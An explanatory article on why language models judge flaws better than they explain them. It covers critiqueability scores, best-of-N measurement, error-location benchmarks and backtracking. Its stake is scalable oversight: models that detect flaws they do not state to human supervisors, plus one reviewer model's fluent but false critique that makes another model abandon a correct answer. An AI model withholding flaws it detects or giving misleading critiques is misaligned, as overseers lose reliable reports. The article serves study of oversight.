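# The gap between detecting flaws and explaining them in language model critiques

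## Detecting, locating, explaining and correcting an error

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can assess text as well as write it, and developers use such models to check summaries, proofs, computer code and the work of other models. The assessment may be a verdict, a bare judgement that an answer is flawed or sound, or a critique, a written statement of a specific flaw. Researchers call a model that gives verdicts or scores a discriminator, and one that writes critiques a critic. The same model is often used for both tasks, but it does not do them equally well.

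*AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (OpenAI, 2022) reported that models were better at telling whether their own summaries had flaws than at writing critiques of them. This gap did not appear to shrink in larger models. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) found that the leading models of the day struggled to find the first error even in simple, unambiguous reasoning. But when the researchers told the model they tested where the error was, it corrected substantially more of its wrong answers than when they pointed it to a random step.

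Both findings depend on pulling apart abilities that ordinary speech lumps together as "spotting a mistake".

### One trace, four abilities

Tyen and colleagues give an example in which PaLM 2, a Google model, had to put the words hypochlorite, ponderosa, phone and credulity in alphabetical order. The model wrote a trace, the sequence of reasoning steps that leads to an answer, in five numbered Thoughts. Thought 1 lists the first letter of each word. Thought 2 puts credulity first and hypochlorite second, and leaves open the order of the two words that start with "p". Thought 3 compares their second letters, "o" and "h". Thought 4 correctly puts phone before ponderosa, but omits hypochlorite when it gives the whole order as credulity, phone, ponderosa. Thought 5 gives the correct final answer of credulity, hypochlorite, phone, ponderosa.

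A critic should answer "sound" if asked about the final answer and "flawed" if asked about the reasoning. These verdicts are compatible, so researchers who do not specify which one they want will count a good critic as a bad one. The critic locates the error by naming Thought 4. It explains the error by writing that the order in Thought 4 leaves out hypochlorite, which Thought 2 had placed between credulity and the two words beginning with "p". It corrects the error by rewriting Thought 4 with all four words.

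A critic may succeed at any one of these tasks and fail at the others. It might correctly call a trace flawed only because most of the traces it sees are flawed. It might correctly name Thought 4 as the faulty step but wrongly claim that phone and ponderosa are out of order. It might also sort the four words again and produce a correct trace without noticing what was wrong with the old one. Judging whether something is flawed is not always the easiest task, either. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) examined pairs of medical notes that models failed to tell apart because they called both notes flawed. On one test set, in about 70 per cent of such pairs, the models had nonetheless cited the sentence that contained the error.

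Models also reach right answers through faulty reasoning in tasks other than word sorting. In the logical-deduction part of the same dataset, 255 of 300 traces end in a wrong answer but 294 contain a mistake, so at least 39 of the 45 traces with a right answer contain one. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, found the same pattern in much harder problems. They had three recent models answer 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, and labelled the final answer and the first false step separately. Of the 237 traces, 24 reached the right answer through reasoning that contained an error. Most of these errors did little harm. The argument for the answer itself failed in only two traces, and the rest of the errors were side remarks, slips that did not affect the result, or false starts and mistakes that the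 model later repaired, as Thought 5 does when it restores the missing word.

Even if they are few, traces that reach the right answer despite an error show that a verdict can hide a failure to check the reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues calculated the score of a rule that flags a trace if and only if its final answer is wrong. The rule scores 0.888 without reading any of the steps, where guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge 1. It misses the errors in all 24 traces that contain one but reach the right answer.

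### How researchers score verdicts

The obvious measure is accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, but it can be misleading when most traces are flawed. Tyen and colleagues chose their traces so that about 85 per cent had wrong answers, so a critic that calls every final answer wrong is right about 85 per cent of the time. Balanced accuracy, the measure behind the scale just mentioned, corrects for this by averaging the share of flawed traces that the critic flags and the share of sound traces that it passes. DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of eight models that Yeadon and colleagues tested, flagged 97 per cent of the flawed traces but also 92 per cent of the sound ones, which gave it a balanced accuracy of 0.525.

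A finer measure uses the probabilities behind the verdict. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, the study behind OpenAI's report, asked their models whether an answer contained flaws and read off the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". From these they computed a critiqueability score:

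$$\text{critiqueability score} = \frac{\Pr[\text{Yes}]}{\Pr[\text{Yes}] + \Pr[\text{No}]}$$

Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6, "No" 0.2, and other words the remaining 0.2. The score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, which excludes the probability given to irrelevant words. Because the score is graded, a researcher can use it to rank two answers even when the model would call both flawed.

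Best-of-N requires ranking. The researcher samples N answers to one question, keeps the answer that a scorer ranks highest (here the one with the lowest critiqueability score), and measures the quality of the answers kept over many questions. A scorer that ranks at random keeps answers of average quality, and one that discriminates better keeps better answers. Saunders and colleagues mainly used N = 2. In that case, even a perfect scorer wins only 75 per cent of comparisons between the answer it keeps and the first of the two samples, if a tie counts as half a win. Half the time they are the same answer, which is a tie, and half the time the kept answer is better. For any N, the maximum win rate is 1 − 1/(2N).

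Saunders and colleagues used best-of-N instead of accuracy, a simpler measure, because they wanted to compare models of different sizes. Larger models produced flawed answers less often, so accuracy would have depended on the mix of answers as well as the discriminator's skill. A discriminator can also raise its accuracy over many questions by recognising which questions are hard, without recognising which answers are bad. Best-of-N avoids this by comparing answers to the same question. More importantly for this subject, a person can also rank the answers using critiques, by reading a critique of each one, judging whether the flaw is real and how severe it is, and keeping the better answer. This puts discrimination (D) and critiquing (C) on the same scale, and the CD gap is the amount by which D exceeds C.

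### How they score locations, explanations and corrections

The usual rule for scoring location is exact match. In typical prompts, such as those that *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reproduces, the model returns the number of the faulty step, or −1 if there is none. On the word-sorting trace, only "4" earns credit. ProcessBench, a widely used test built from mathematical solutions, takes the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on fully correct ones, as *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes. A critic that always answers "no error" therefore scores zero, even though it is right about every correct solution, because it is wrong about every flawed one.

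An exact-match score can be no more reliable than the label it is matched against. The annotators who marked the simple traces for Tyen and colleagues agreed almost perfectly. In the pilot for the physics study, pairs of annotators agreed 86 per cent of the time on whether a trace contained an error, but only 43 per cent of the time on the exact step, which limits confidence in the main result. Without access to the reference answer, the eight models on average flagged 62 per cent of the 107 flawed traces and named the first false step in 26 per cent. The second figure could not exceed the first, because Yeadon and colleagues counted an error as located only if the model had also flagged the trace. But the gap was large, and in well over half of the flawed traces they flagged, the models named the wrong step.

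Results on longer tasks are similar. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested models on records of AI agents, which are models that carry out many actions in sequence. On software-engineering records, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found the exact step where the run went wrong 21.9 per cent of the time, and came within three steps of it 48.7 per cent of the time. Its F1 score for telling failed runs from successful ones was 69.9 per cent. F1 combines the share of failed runs that the model catches with the share of its alarms that are right, so it is not directly comparable with the location rate. Both studies compare verdicts with locations, and neither measures whether the model could have said what the error was.

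Explanations have no answer key, so a person or a program has to judge them. A program can do this on artificial tasks. In Saunders and colleagues' alphabetical sorting task, for example, a critique must name a missing word, an extra word, or two neighbouring words in the wrong order, and a few lines of code can check the claim. For summaries, they had people mark each critique as helpful or not, which is a loose standard. When asked to criticise a summary of a speech by Mike Pompeo, their largest model wrote several times that "principals" should be "principles", and the labeller accepted this correct but minor point as helpful. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) therefore separates a critique's correctness, clarity, centrality (whether it bears on anything that matters) and strength. According to its guidelines, adding a significantly false claim to a good critique will typically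 lower its correctness but not its strength.

Critiques that are specific, fluent and wrong are a more serious problem. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a model that reviewed a correct solution to a counting problem whose answer was 17. The reviewer objected that the solution had overlooked the nine-point circle, a real theorem of geometry, and that the true number must be smaller. In response, the model under review changed its answer to 7. A judge who grades critiques on style and detail would have rated this one highly.

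Corrections seem easiest to score, because a new final answer is either right or wrong. Tyen and colleagues took the trace up to the faulty step, had the model regenerate that step until it came out different (with at most eight attempts), let it continue to the end, and checked the answer. In the word-sorting trace, the answer was already right, so even a perfect repair of Thought 4 can't improve the result, while a poor one could make the answer wrong. The researchers therefore reported results separately for originally right and originally wrong answers. They also didn't tell the model what the error was, and a successful correction doesn't prove that the model could have explained it. When the answer is a text with no single right version, such as a summary, people compare the new version with the old and say which is better.

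Dividing the work this way has become fairly standard. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) scores models separately on four tasks: saying whether a solution has an error, finding the first wrong step, naming the type of error, and producing a correct solution. The third task is narrower than a critique because the model picks from error types defined in the prompt, but researchers can score it without a human judge.

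### Why supervisors want reasons

Even if verdicts are more reliable than critiques, critiques could help people judge answers when training models. Much of that training relies on people who rate the model's answers, and it works only as far as those people can tell good answers from bad. Few people can find every bug in a large program or every factual error in a long essay, so a model trained on their ratings may learn to produce answers that look right but contain errors the raters miss. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising model outputs that people cannot reliably judge unaided. One of the simplest proposals is to have a model point out the flaws and a person check them.

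The proposal in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rests on the observation that a reader who cannot certify a 50-page proof can often still decide whether one particular step follows from the one before. The paper therefore defines a critique as a claim together with a witness, which is something a checker can verify from a short excerpt, such as a counterexample, a failing test or a contradiction between two lines. For the word-sorting trace, the witness is Thought 2 set beside Thought 4, and a person can see that a word is missing without judging the rest of the trace.

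A critique that survives checking establishes that the answer is flawed, but an answer that attracts no such critique may be sound or may have met weak critics. Marro and colleagues also concede that some subjects, including matters of taste, do not allow critiques that establish a flaw in this way. Even so, a critique gives the supervisor something to check, which a score does not. The largest model of Saunders and colleagues gave a critiqueability score of 0.878 to a summary of a city's measures against the coronavirus, which is only grounds for suspicion. The same model's critique that the last sentence was irrelevant directs the reader to a sentence about hate crimes, which was indeed irrelevant. When a model's verdicts are better than its critiques, its supervisor will receive warnings without checkable reasons and must either trust or ignore them.

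Researchers disagree about what causes the gaps, and the evidence supports three main explanations. The first is that models recognise flaws they do not state, so a correct verdict draws on information missing from the critique. The second is that the difficulty lies in finding the error, because models can correct much of what they get wrong once they are given its location. The third is that the gaps come largely from the task and the method of measurement, since changing either can shrink or even reverse a gap.

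## The case that models recognise flaws they do not state

If a model judges answers better than it criticises them, the simplest explanation is that its critiques leave out some of the information behind its verdicts. OpenAI drew this conclusion in 2022, writing that its models knew about some problems that they "can't or don't articulate". A model may be unable to put a flaw it has detected into words, much as a person may recognise a voice but be unable to describe it. Or it may be able to describe the flaw, but its training has not made it likely to do so. In both cases, the supervisor does not learn from the critique about a flaw that the model detected.

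Most of the evidence for this view comes from Saunders and colleagues, who designed their experiment to rule out some of the ordinary reasons a critic might be weak. Their models date from the first half of 2022 and are much weaker than current ones, so the experiment can show that a gap between detecting and explaining flaws is possible and how to measure it, but not how large it is today.

### One model for every task

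A critic might miss flaws simply because it is a worse model than the discriminator or learned from different texts. Saunders and colleagues avoided this by fine-tuning one model (training it further on examples) to answer questions, judge whether an answer had flaws, write critiques, judge whether a critique was valid and helpful, and revise answers. Since the same network did all these jobs, the researchers expected the critic to know about any mistake that the answering model "knows about".

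The main task was topic-based summarisation, in which the model summarises one aspect of a text. One passage was a story about a quiet king who does all the work himself and turns out in the last line to be Steve from the video game Minecraft. A summary of the setting described a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should mention that the setting is a video game. Hired labellers wrote more than 6,000 questions for this task, with summaries, about more than 2,000 stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages.

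The labelers then criticised answers that the model had written. They rated each flaw as minor, medium, major or critical, with each level meant to be about twice as severe as the one below. An answer counted as flawed only if a labeler had written a critique of it, so the model learned to judge answers only from flaws that someone had described. If it could detect these flaws but not name them, that can't be because they were impossible to describe.

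The layout of the training examples also tied verdicts closely to critiques, since the same model produced both after reading the same text. Each example presented the passage, the question and the answer, followed by an instruction that asked whether there were any critiques and, if so, told the model to write one. Then came "Yes" or "No", with a critique directly after any "Yes". The researchers computed a critiqueability score from the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" just before a critique would begin. To get a critique, they supplied the "Yes" themselves, so the model had to name a flaw even in an answer it would have passed.

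The design gave both tasks access to the same information, but the model may not have learned them equally well. The training data for summaries contained about twice as many verdicts as critiques (31,279 against 15,277). Critiques are also harder to learn, because a critique is a sentence that can go wrong in many ways, whereas a verdict is a choice between two words.

Saunders and colleagues fine-tuned five models to see whether the gap changed with capability. They ranked the models by loss rather than size because the models had been trained on different data before the experiment. Loss measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen.

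They also trained models on four artificial tasks for which a program could check both the answers and the critiques. The tasks were adding two six-digit numbers, sorting words alphabetically, answering multiple-choice questions about a text (from the RACE dataset), and solving 3-SAT logic puzzles. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses, each containing three conditions, and the model has to make each variable true or false so that at least one condition in every clause holds. In one example, a clause required g to be false, f to be true, or a to be true. The model's answer made g true and both f and a false, so the clause failed, and a correct critique only had to name that clause.

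### How the measurement works

The measurement is the best-of-N comparison from the previous section, with N = 2. Discrimination (D) is the quality of the answers the researcher selects by critiqueability score, and critiquing (C) is the quality of those selected by the severity of their critiques. Generation (G), the baseline, is the quality of an average sample.

For C, a person reads one critique of each answer. A critique that the person rejects counts as the least severe. On the artificial tasks, a program replaces the person and marks each critique only as valid or invalid.

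The three gaps are GD (D minus G), GC (C minus G) and CD (D minus C). Saunders and colleagues measured quality in several ways, including a rating from 1 to 7 and the share of answers in which labelers found no flaw. The most convenient measure for comparing models is the win rate against an ordinary answer from the same model, with a tie counted as half a win. G is always 0.5 on this measure.

The general ceiling on the win rate assumes that no two samples are equally good. A perfect scorer then wins unless the ordinary answer is itself the best of the N, which happens with probability 1/N and makes the comparison a tie:

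$$\frac{N-1}{N} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{N} = 1 - \frac{1}{2N}$$

The ceiling is 0.75 for N = 2 and about 0.94 for N = 8. If the researcher compared the kept answer with a fresh third sample instead, the ceiling for N = 2 would be two thirds, since each of the three answers is equally likely to be the best. In practice, labelers sometimes call two different answers equally good, which brings the original N = 2 ceiling below 0.75.

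When answers are simply right or wrong, ties are very common, and the win rate depends only on accuracy. Let acc be the share of kept answers that are right, acc_G the share of ordinary answers that are right, and b the share of questions on which both are right. The kept answer wins when it is right and the ordinary one is wrong, which happens on a share acc − b of the questions. It loses on a share acc_G − b. All other questions are ties. Adding the wins to half the ties gives

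$$\text{win rate} = \frac{1 + \text{wins} - \text{losses}}{2} = \frac{1 + \text{acc} - \text{acc}_G}{2}$$

because b cancels. A gain of 10 percentage points in accuracy thus appears as a gain of 5 points in the win rate.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a model answers each question twice, and each answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right, independently of the other. Both answers are then right for 36 per cent of questions (0.6 × 0.6) and both are wrong for 16 per cent (0.4 × 0.4). The remaining 48 per cent have one right answer and one wrong one, and the researcher's choice of which answer to keep matters only for these questions.

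If the discriminator picks the right answer in 75 per cent of mixed pairs, the accuracy of the kept answers is 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.75 = 0.72.

Suppose also that the critic names a real flaw in 25 per cent of wrong answers, and that the person checking the critiques never makes a mistake. In a quarter of the mixed pairs, the person sees a valid critique of the wrong answer and keeps the right one. In the rest, neither critique is valid, so the person chooses at random and is right half the time. The person therefore keeps the right answer in 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5 per cent of mixed pairs, and overall accuracy is 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.625 = 0.66.

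| Way of choosing (invented numbers) | Right answer kept in mixed pairs | Accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| G: ordinary sample | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| C: severity of critiques | 62.5% | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| D: critiqueability score | 75% | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Perfect scorer | 100% | 0.84 | 0.62 |

The CD gap is 0.06 in accuracy and 0.03 in win rate. To close it, the critic would have to name a real flaw in 50 per cent of wrong answers, twice as many as it does now. Even a perfect scorer reaches a win rate of only 0.62 here, because more than half of the pairs are ties. The highest possible win rate is 0.625, for a model that is right half the time and so produces the most mixed pairs. A gap of a few points in win rate can therefore reflect a large difference in ability, and researchers need many comparisons to tell it from chance.

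### The gap on summaries and logic puzzles

On topic-based summarization, Saunders and colleagues found a positive CD gap, meaning that they selected better summaries when they relied on the model's verdicts (D) than when they relied on human ratings of its critiques (C). The gap was about the same for weaker and stronger models, though both D and C may have improved slightly relative to G as the models became more capable.

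The gap was also positive on 3-SAT, though it was negative on some other artificial tasks, such as addition. A program did all the grading for 3-SAT, so labelers' mistakes and preferences can't explain the result. The difficulty of the puzzle can't explain it either, because the method compares two answers to the same puzzle. The discriminator must have been using some information about the answers themselves, and the critic made less use of it.

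The positive gaps are more impressive because the method gives the critic an advantage. A person or program checks every critique before it counts, but nobody checks the verdicts. In the invented example, a critic with no idea what was wrong could guess at a flaw without penalty, because the checker would reject bad guesses. Saunders and colleagues point out that this gives C, but not D, a small amount of search against the truth. If verdicts and critiques made equally good use of the same information, one would expect C to be higher than D.

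The basic comparison also puts the critic at a disadvantage. The critiqueability score uses the model's probabilities, whereas C depends on a single critique drawn partly at random. For the summaries, the researchers varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choice is, and used the same temperature for an answer and its critique. A model might well write a worse critique than it could have, and so appear unable to state a flaw that it would have stated on another attempt.

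### Giving the critic eight attempts

Saunders and colleagues tested this by having the model write eight critiques of each answer. In one version, a person read all eight and judged the answer by the most severe valid flaw. In another, the person read one critique, which the model chose using its helpfulness score, the probability it assigns to a critique being valid and helpful. Both versions worked better than a single critique, and showing all eight worked better than showing only the one the model chose. C still seemed to fall short of D.

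Part of the original gap, then, came from judging the critic on one attempt. The remaining gap is better evidence that the model has information it doesn't state, but eight attempts don't exhaust what it could say, and some may repeat the same point. For the summary of Mike Pompeo's speech, the model's eight critiques included five different wordings, all about the spelling of "principals", so they didn't reveal any other flaw the model may have detected.

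The researchers also tried ranking answers without people, using the helpfulness scores of the answers' critiques. An answer with a convincing critique counted as bad. This worked about as well as having a person rate a single critique, but the results were noisy, and it was unclear whether writing eight critiques helped.

A separate test gave a clearer result. Labelers wrote pairs of answers, one honest and one deliberately misleading, with a flaw meant to be hard to spot. The researchers therefore knew which answer was worse without relying on readers to notice the flaw. The largest model wrote several critiques of each answer, and the highest helpfulness score among them was used to measure how bad the answer was. This method became better at picking out the honest answer as the number of critiques rose, but it never did as well as the critiqueability score and appeared to be levelling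 off below it.

This is probably the study's best support for the view that verdicts contain more information than critiques, since it avoids the problem of readers overlooking flaws. However, the model rather than a person decided which critiques were good, and Saunders and colleagues suspected that its helpfulness score favoured minor complaints over serious ones. The model may have named the intended flaw but given more credit to a complaint about wording. In that case, it did state the flaw but failed to recognise which critique mattered.

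### Doubts about the summarization result

In the main experiment, labelers like those who supplied the training data decided which summaries were better. They were not always reliable. Two labelers comparing a pair of answers agreed about 75 per cent of the time, and no more often about critiques. Labelers also missed flaws that they accepted once a model pointed them out.

Such errors could create a CD gap even if the model stated every flaw it had detected. If a person wrongly rejects a valid critique, C goes down, but D doesn't change, because no one reads a critique before accepting the discriminator's verdict. A false critique has the same effect when it persuades the person to discard the better answer. The discriminator learned to predict what labelers would object to, so it may also have learned some of their blind spots, which would raise its score when the same labelers evaluate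 it. Labeler error could account for part of the gap on summaries, but it can't account for every positive gap, since none of this applies to 3-SAT.

The second doubt is that Saunders and colleagues trained their critic only by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. A critic trained this way tends to write the critique that a labeler would probably have written, which may not describe the worst flaw or the flaw that led the model to its verdict. They thought their critic unlikely to produce a critique that no labeler would have written. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that people prefer, could favour less typical and more useful critiques. OpenAI added it two years later for the critic described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). The gap found in 2022 may therefore consist largely of flaws that the model could have stated but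 didn't.

The measurements were also imprecise. The study's error bars extend one standard error in each direction, about half the width of the more common 95 per cent intervals, so the true values will often lie outside them. The researchers found no trend on summaries, but with noisy estimates from only five models, this doesn't establish that the gap stays the same. Saunders and colleagues described the gaps as specific to the task, and said it was not apparent whether anyone could close the CD gap in general.

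### Why knowledge might not reach the critique

People also make many ordinary judgements that they can't easily explain. Saunders and colleagues give the example of someone who can tell at a glance that a photograph shows a cat, but would find it hard to explain why the animal is not a dog. Someone may also know how to smile for a camera but struggle to say why another person's smile looks false. The researchers suggest that a model's verdicts may likewise rest on rules of thumb or statistical patterns that are often correct but hard to explain.

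Even in a task as explicit as 3-SAT, a model relying on statistical evidence can be confident that an answer is flawed without knowing which clause fails. In another invented example, a puzzle has 20 clauses, and the model considers each clause 10 per cent likely to fail for a given answer, independently of the others. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent, so the model is right to give a confident verdict that the answer is flawed. But a critique that names any one clause has only a 10 per cent chance of being correct. If the model names eight different clauses, the chance that at least one of them fails rises to 57 per cent, still well below 88. Several attempts would then narrow the gap without closing it, as happened with the summaries.

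A model of this kind has good evidence that something is wrong but poor evidence about what, so it has no specific flaw to report. Saunders and colleagues did not investigate how their models reached their verdicts on 3-SAT, so the example shows only that a positive CD gap can occur without the model having identified a flaw and left it unstated.

On summaries, the pattern might have even less to do with the flaw. According to the study, a discriminator could recognise a labeler's writing style and guess that this labeler's answers tend to attract criticism. It would then be right more often than chance without detecting any flaw in the answer. This would help less in the test with honest and misleading answers because, by the study's description, the same labeler wrote both the honest answer and the misleading one. But people trying to mislead may write differently, and a discriminator could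 use that difference.

The contrary view is that a discriminator is good because training can connect it to any of the model's knowledge. Jan Leike, a co-author, defended this view in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. As a model processes a text, each of its neurons computes a number, called an activation, and the model's knowledge about the text must be somewhere in these activations. Fine-tuning adjusts the whole network, so the discriminator's verdict can draw on activations anywhere in it.

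Leike illustrated this with a deliberately unrealistic case in which a single neuron tracks whether a piece of code is bad. The number of labelled examples needed to find that neuron grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. If each example rules out half of the remaining candidates, 20 examples can pick one neuron out of a million, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. On this argument, a discriminator with enough good data gives a fair estimate of what the model has detected, or "can smell" in Leike's words, and the CD gap shows how much of that it doesn't mention.

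He also described a stricter way to measure the gap. A person or a model inserts a subtle flaw into a good answer. The researcher then compares how often a discriminator can tell the two versions apart with how often a critic mentions the inserted flaw. The critic gets no credit for complaining about something else. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that the discriminator might learn to detect what looks like a problem to people rather than what is one. Leike replied that it is easier to check why the altered version is worse than to check the whole answer, but agreed that "ground truth" was too strong a term for the resulting labels.

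A hypothesis from *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024) might explain how such a discriminator could use information that the critic can't. The study fine-tuned GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, to sort texts by simple rules, such as whether a text contained exactly one of two words. The model learned to classify the texts but was poor at stating the rule. The study suggests that fine-tuning may have done little more than add a linear classifier, a weighted sum of the model's last activations that yields the label, in which case nothing would connect the rule to the parts of the model that produce explanations. The study did not test this hypothesis, which applies only partly to the OpenAI experiment, where the model was also trained to write critiques.

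### Signs of unstated knowledge in later models

Research published in 2026 has found similar gaps in newer models, though mostly between other pairs of abilities. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, gave models pairs of sentences in 101 languages, one grammatical and one with a small error. They first checked whether a model assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, then asked it which sentence was correct. Meta's open model Llama 3 was right 79 per cent of the time by the first method and 57 per cent by the second, where guessing gives 50. The version tested had been trained to follow instructions, so it had learned to answer such questions.

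The probabilities held grammatical information that was missing from the explicit answers. However, those answers were only verdicts, without explanations. The result suggests that a model can detect more than its verdicts show, but leaves open whether it could explain the error. Explicit answers can also score higher than probabilities. The instruction-trained version of Google's newer Gemma 4 scored 76 per cent by probability and 82 per cent when Chen and Jumelet asked it directly.

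A second line of work concerns how much of human judgement anyone can write down. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 2.8 million texts with records of how people had received them, such as whether a conference accepted a paper or how users of a mathematics forum voted on an answer. They trained one set of models to predict these outcomes from the texts, and another to predict them only from each text's scores on a list of written criteria and automatic checks. They used four different methods to search for criteria, and estimated how much the ones they had not found would add.

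The models that read the texts predicted preferences better than written criteria and checks did in all seven fields studied by Spangher and colleagues. The criteria and checks captured at least 85 per cent of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61 to 85 per cent in humour, fiction and peer review. This fits the idea that a trained judge can pick up on qualities that nobody has put into words, and suggests that the problem is worse where quality is a matter of taste. But Spangher and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the remainder is tacit knowledge. A model could also do much better than any list of criteria and still be able to explain what is wrong with a particular answer, because a list has to apply to every text, while a critique can mention something peculiar to one.

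The most direct recent evidence comes from a model's internal activations. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads these activations, to predict whether the model's reasoning had gone wrong. On Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, one version of the probe gave a wrong reasoning trace a higher error score than a correct one about 94 per cent of the time, though the test had only 100 examples. On common-sense science questions, such probes did so between 63 and 69 per cent of the time, where chance is 50.

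In one mathematics problem, the model used 30 as the number of days in a week and answered 7,800 instead of 1,820. It rated its confidence at five out of five. The probe gave this trace an error score of 0.932, compared with 0.004 for a correct trace. The model's activations therefore contained evidence of an error that its confidence rating did not reflect. But the probe gave only one score for the whole trace, so a reader would still have had to find the incorrect number of days.

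## The case that finding the error is the obstacle

The second explanation of the gaps is that models struggle with critiques because they have trouble finding the flaw, which they must do before they can name it.

The main evidence comes from Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues. They tested models from 2023, so the scores are out of date, but researchers still disagree in later studies about what the experiment shows.

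### Traces with the first error marked

Tyen and colleagues needed traces in which nobody would dispute where the first error was. They had PaLM 2 answer questions from five tasks in BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests for language models, and released the 2,186 traces as a dataset called BIG-Bench Mistake. The tasks were word sorting, keeping track of objects that people swap, working out an order from clues (logical deduction), multi-step arithmetic, and closing a series of brackets in the right order (Dyck languages). PaLM 2 did badly on all five, and people can see the mistakes without expert knowledge.

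On four of the tasks, at least three people read each trace. They marked each step as right or wrong and stopped at the first wrong one, because a later step may follow correctly from an earlier mistake. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.979 to 0.998, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. For the brackets, a program did most of the marking. The annotators had no special training, but they saw the correct answer beside each trace. The models' prompts, as the study describes them, did not include it. The annotators' agreement shows that the labels are reliable, but it is weaker evidence that people would have beaten the models under the same conditions.

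### Three ways to ask for the error

The researchers tested five models with three prompts. The first prompt showed the whole trace and asked for the number of the first wrong step, or "No" if there was none. The second took the steps one at a time and asked whether each was correct. The third did the same but had the model reason in writing before each judgement. With the second and third prompts, the first step the model rejected counted as its answer.

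GPT-4 did best. With the second prompt, it gave the exact location of the mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, for 52.87 per cent of traces, averaged over the five tasks. It scored 39.80 per cent with the first prompt and 43.40 per cent with the third. PaLM 2, which had written the traces, never reached 25 per cent.

These averages combine very different scores. When GPT-4 reasoned about each step, it scored 90.67 per cent on the shuffled objects and 10.33 per cent on logical deduction. Both tasks are simple and the prompts were of the same kind, so the results are hard to explain as a general inability to find errors.

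Closer checking also produced more false alarms. On the bracket task, GPT-4 passed 98 per cent of the sound traces when it read them whole, 79 per cent when it judged each step, and 14 per cent when it reasoned about each step. With the same three prompts, it found the error in 7, 41 and 44 per cent of the flawed traces. Tyen and colleagues suggest that every extra judgement gives the model another chance to report a mistake. If a critic wrongly rejects 5 per cent of sound steps, it will pass a sound trace of 24 steps only 29 per cent of the time (0.95²⁴).

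A critic that names the wrong step may still be right that the answer is wrong. The researchers therefore turned the reported locations into verdicts on the final answer, counting any reported mistake as "wrong" and none as "right". They computed one F1 score for spotting wrong answers and another for spotting right answers, then averaged the two, weighting each by how common that kind of answer was. A critic that calls every answer wrong scores about 78, because 85 per cent of the answers are wrong. In 41 of the 60 combinations of model, task and prompt, the verdicts scored no higher than that, although GPT-4's scored higher in 10 of its 15.

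On logical deduction, even a perfect mistake finder would score only about 82, assuming that every wrong answer comes from a trace with a mistake. Most of the traces with right answers also contain a mistake, and flagging those lowers its score. The researchers also never asked for a verdict on its own, so the low scores do not contradict Saunders and colleagues' finding that verdicts can be better than critiques.

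### Backtracking to the first error

To test correction separately, Tyen and colleagues had PaLM 2 redo its own traces from the first annotated error, a method they call backtracking. PaLM 2 wrote each original trace at temperature 0, always picking the most probable next word. It rewrote the faulty step at temperature 1, so that the result could vary, and generated the remaining steps at temperature 0. For the new step, the researchers reused the prompt that had produced the original trace, which didn't mention a mistake. They left traces with no annotated error unchanged.

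For comparison, the researchers ran the same procedure from randomly chosen locations. The table gives their results as percentages. The last column, calculated from the true-location results, is the starting accuracy above which backtracking would lower accuracy overall.

| Task | Wrong answers corrected: true location | Wrong answers corrected: random location | Right answers lost: true location | Right answers lost: random location | Break-even accuracy |
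|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.53 | 11.76 | 11.11 | 15.56 | 68 |
| Shuffled objects | 43.92 | 20.39 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 87 |
| Logical deduction | 36.86 | 21.57 | 11.43 | 13.33 | 76 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.04 | 10.59 | 0.00 | 8.89 | none |
| Dyck languages | 18.06 | 5.16 | 6.82 | 15.91 | 73 |

Using the true error location produced 1.7 to 3.5 times as many corrections as using a random one. The advantage was greatest for the bracket traces, which average 24.5 steps, so a random choice rarely falls on the error. Even with the true location, PaLM 2 corrected fewer than half of its wrong answers on every task.

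### When backtracking does harm

Whether the gains from backtracking outweigh the losses depends on how many answers were right to begin with. Let *a* be the share that starts out right, *g* the share of wrong answers that backtracking corrects, and *l* the share of right answers that it loses. It breaks even when the two effects cancel:

$$(1-a)\,g = a\,l \quad\Longrightarrow\quad a = \frac{g}{g+l}$$

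For the shuffled objects, the break-even starting accuracy is 0.4392 / (0.4392 + 0.0667), or about 87 per cent. Tyen and colleagues calculate that a starting accuracy of 50 per cent would rise to 68.6 per cent, and one of 99 per cent would fall to 92.8 per cent. With random locations, the break-even point is about 75 per cent.

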